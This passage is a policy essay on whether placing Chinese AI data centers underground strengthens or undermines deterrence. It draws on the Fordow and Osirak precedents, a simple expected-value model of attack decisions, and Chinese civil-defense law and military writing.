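Protecting data centers reduces what an attacker gains by bombing them but adds little to the retaliation the attacker faces. If the United States bombed Chinese data centers, China would retaliate with its armed forces, whose strength in the short term depends very little on how many AI chips survived. Protecting missiles adds much more to retaliation, because those that survive can destroy the attacker's cities within an hour.

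Protecting a small share of computing also deters attack less than protecting a small share of nuclear forces. A few surviving warheads could kill millions of people, so they may be enough to deter. But protecting even 30 percent of China's AI computing would barely deter an attacker planning a single strike, unless the supply of chips had stopped or the protected chips formed one large training cluster.

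Whether hardening makes conflict more likely also depends on what the protected machines are for. Many Cold War strategists thought that protecting missiles was stabilizing but protecting cities was destabilizing, because a state whose cities were safe might be more willing to start a war. The United States and the Soviet Union partly accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. A cluster used for online shopping threatens nobody, however deep it is, but if rivals believe that a cluster is about to produce a way around their nuclear deterrent, they will see its protection as preparation for an attack.

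They may be wrong to believe this. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, which could use decoys, isolated computer systems and other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, a protected Chinese cluster is much less dangerous to the United States than MAIM implies. But as Mueller points out, leaders act on what they believe about AI, and they could start a war over a capability that never arrives.

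Hardening its data centers could also make a state more willing to attack its rival's. One reason for China not to sabotage American data centers is that the United States could do the same to Chinese ones. Mueller notes that a state losing the AI race might accept such an exchange anyway, since its rival would lose more. If China's best cluster were inside a mountain, China could hope to sabotage American data centers without losing that cluster in return.

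### Striking before the site is finished

In 2011 and 2012, Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, made the best-known argument about a closing window. He warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity," in which its nuclear program would be too dispersed and too well protected for Israel to stop. Fordow was a large part of the concern. On this view, Israel might have to act before Iran had decided to build a bomb. American officials felt less hurried, partly because their heavier bombs could reach deeper.

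Israel didn't attack at the time. Sanctions and negotiations followed, and Israel and the United States struck only in June 2025. So a closing window can create strong pressure for war without causing one immediately, and it closes later for a better-armed attacker. Israel had acted sooner against Iraq, bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981 before it was fueled, partly because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material.

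Hardening a data center can provoke an attack or prevent one, depending on how much the attacker expects to lose in the conflict. Suppose a government values stopping a rival's AI project at 100 if the project is dangerous and at zero if it is harmless. The government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the project is dangerous, and expects to find out in about a year. An attack has an 80 percent chance of success before the site is hardened, but only a 30 percent chance afterward.

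Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 100, or 48, minus the losses from the conflict. If the government waits and the danger proves real, an attack is worth 80 against an unprotected site but only 30 against a protected one, again minus those losses.

| Cost of the conflict | If the rival builds no protection | If protection will be ready within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Waits, then attacks if the danger is real | Attacks now |
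| 60 | Waits, then attacks if the danger is real | Never attacks |
| 90 | Never attacks | Never attacks |

With these numbers, protection provokes an attack when losses from the conflict are below 48, prevents one when they are between 48 and 80, and makes no difference above 80. The numbers are invented, but losses from a war with China would be high on any such scale because of its nuclear weapons and air defenses. Hardening there is therefore more likely to prevent an attack or change nothing than to provoke one. The danger grows if a government believes its survival is at stake, because it would then value stopping the project far more highly.

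The expected consequences of a strike also depend on how other countries would react. Wildeford and Delaney argued in 2025 that most people regarded missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that norms adapt to strategic realities. In wartime, they seem to have done so. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes how, ten days after Iran's first attacks on Amazon, a strike hit a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah that held salary data for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But these attacks are poor evidence that a government would bomb China in peacetime, because they took place during an existing war and in countries without nuclear weapons.

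A rival also never completely loses the chance to attack a buried data center, because it can still interrupt the work by hitting the outdoor equipment. A half-built cave is a poor target because operators install the chips last. An attacker would have to hit the chips on the surface before they moved underground, which could mean bombing many working data centers because of one construction site.

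### Can outsiders tell what a cave is for?

Outsiders could probably distinguish a storage vault from a large AI cluster, because the cluster needs far more outdoor power and cooling equipment. They would find it much harder to tell whether the cluster was used by a shopping company or the military, because both would use the same chips.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, call this a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are nearly indistinguishable, and inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would also learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to give military AI distinct hardware or safety procedures. Inspectors would still have to enter a cave data center to check for these differences.

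The construction is ambiguous, since many ordinary Chinese buildings have blast doors. Saving energy and backing up data are also real reasons to build inside a hill. A company with a secret military customer could give the same reasons, and an outsider could not easily check them.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how misreading China's AI activity could lead to war. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Fear of missing a real threat could push them to attack too early. Knowing this, China would have a reason to strike first. Caves would make the problem worse by hiding the size and layout of the computer halls.

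Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger by inspecting data centers and verifying where chips are. This is a fair answer to Arnold, but inspections require China's consent. A government could reassure others by publishing a cave's power capacity and letting inspectors check who uses it, but it would refuse if it relied on secrecy for protection.

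### If sabotage only delays a project

David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, Abecassis argues that delay alone would not deter a government that expected to gain world dominance. The saboteur would have to threaten something else that government valued, such as targets unrelated to AI. Hardening adds to this problem because an attacker that can do less damage to the computers may be more tempted to threaten the rest of the country.

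Abecassis also finds MAIM's argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections the saboteur can't tell when to carry out the threat. The timing would be especially hard to judge for a hidden or buried site.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. It might as well continue and try to protect itself. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, dispersal already provides much of the protection that a cave would.

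Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to stop a program to be useful. If states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision, a rival might choose safer ones. They also expect pressure to build in steps, which would leave time to negotiate. This is a reasonable defense of limited sabotage, but it leaves open what to do if a rival responds to the first step by moving underground.

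The researcher who built the 2026 model of strikes on AI computing warns that an attack meant to buy time for safety research would encourage the victim to disperse its leading projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence control. Developers there would concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. The attacker would gain some time, but safety researchers could do less with it.

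Israel's 1981 attack destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it also led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons program. An AI program driven underground by bombing would be similarly hard to monitor, and its managers would have good reason to distrust any offer of inspections.

### Chinese writing on wartime protection

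Chinese law treats protecting important infrastructure in wartime as a normal duty. The Civil Air Defense Law of 1996 requires the responsible departments to protect important economic targets and to prepare plans for emergency repairs. Its examples include factories, research bases, communications hubs and power stations. It does not list data centers, but a large one could plausibly qualify, and both protection and repair planning would suit it well.

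Chinese military writers have considered such attacks as both defenders and attackers. After NATO's air war against Serbia in 1999, China's armed forces promoted training in how to withstand precision strikes, electronic jamming and surveillance. Their engineers have calculated how much rock a deep installation needs to withstand penetrating bombs. Chinese military writers also discuss paralyzing an enemy by attacking the information systems that hold its forces together, as Jeffrey Engstrom showed in a 2018 study for RAND. Because Chinese planners intend to use this approach themselves, they presumably expect an enemy to try it against China.

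The nearest Chinese counterpart to the first-strike argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang, then at Renmin University in Beijing, argued that China deters a nuclear attack by leaving its enemy unsure whether a first strike would destroy every missile. Tunnels add to this uncertainty by hiding missiles as well as protecting them. Arnold sees uncertainty as a cause of war, but means uncertainty about what a site is for, which may lead a rival to assume the worst. A secret AI data center in a cave would leave a rival unsure both what it was for and whether an attack on it would work.

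Official plans for computing emphasize growth, efficiency and access. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, the industry ministry's (MIIT) program for 2023 to 2025, calls for more supercomputing and AI computing with lower energy use and carbon emissions. It also sets a target of full disaster-recovery coverage for core and important data in key industries, which gives companies a civilian reason to want protected data storage. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) presents the network planned for 2026 to 2030 as a way for regions to work together and provide computing on demand. Such a network could also help users move their work elsewhere after an attack, whether or not its planners had war in mind.

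These differences in outlook could cause a misjudgment. An American official who thinks in terms of MAIM might see a new cave data center as an attempt to escape deterrence, while the Chinese officials who approved it saw it as civil defense or a safe place for backups. If the United States demanded that China leave its AI computing exposed, China could reply that the country with several times as much computing was asking the weaker side to disarm.
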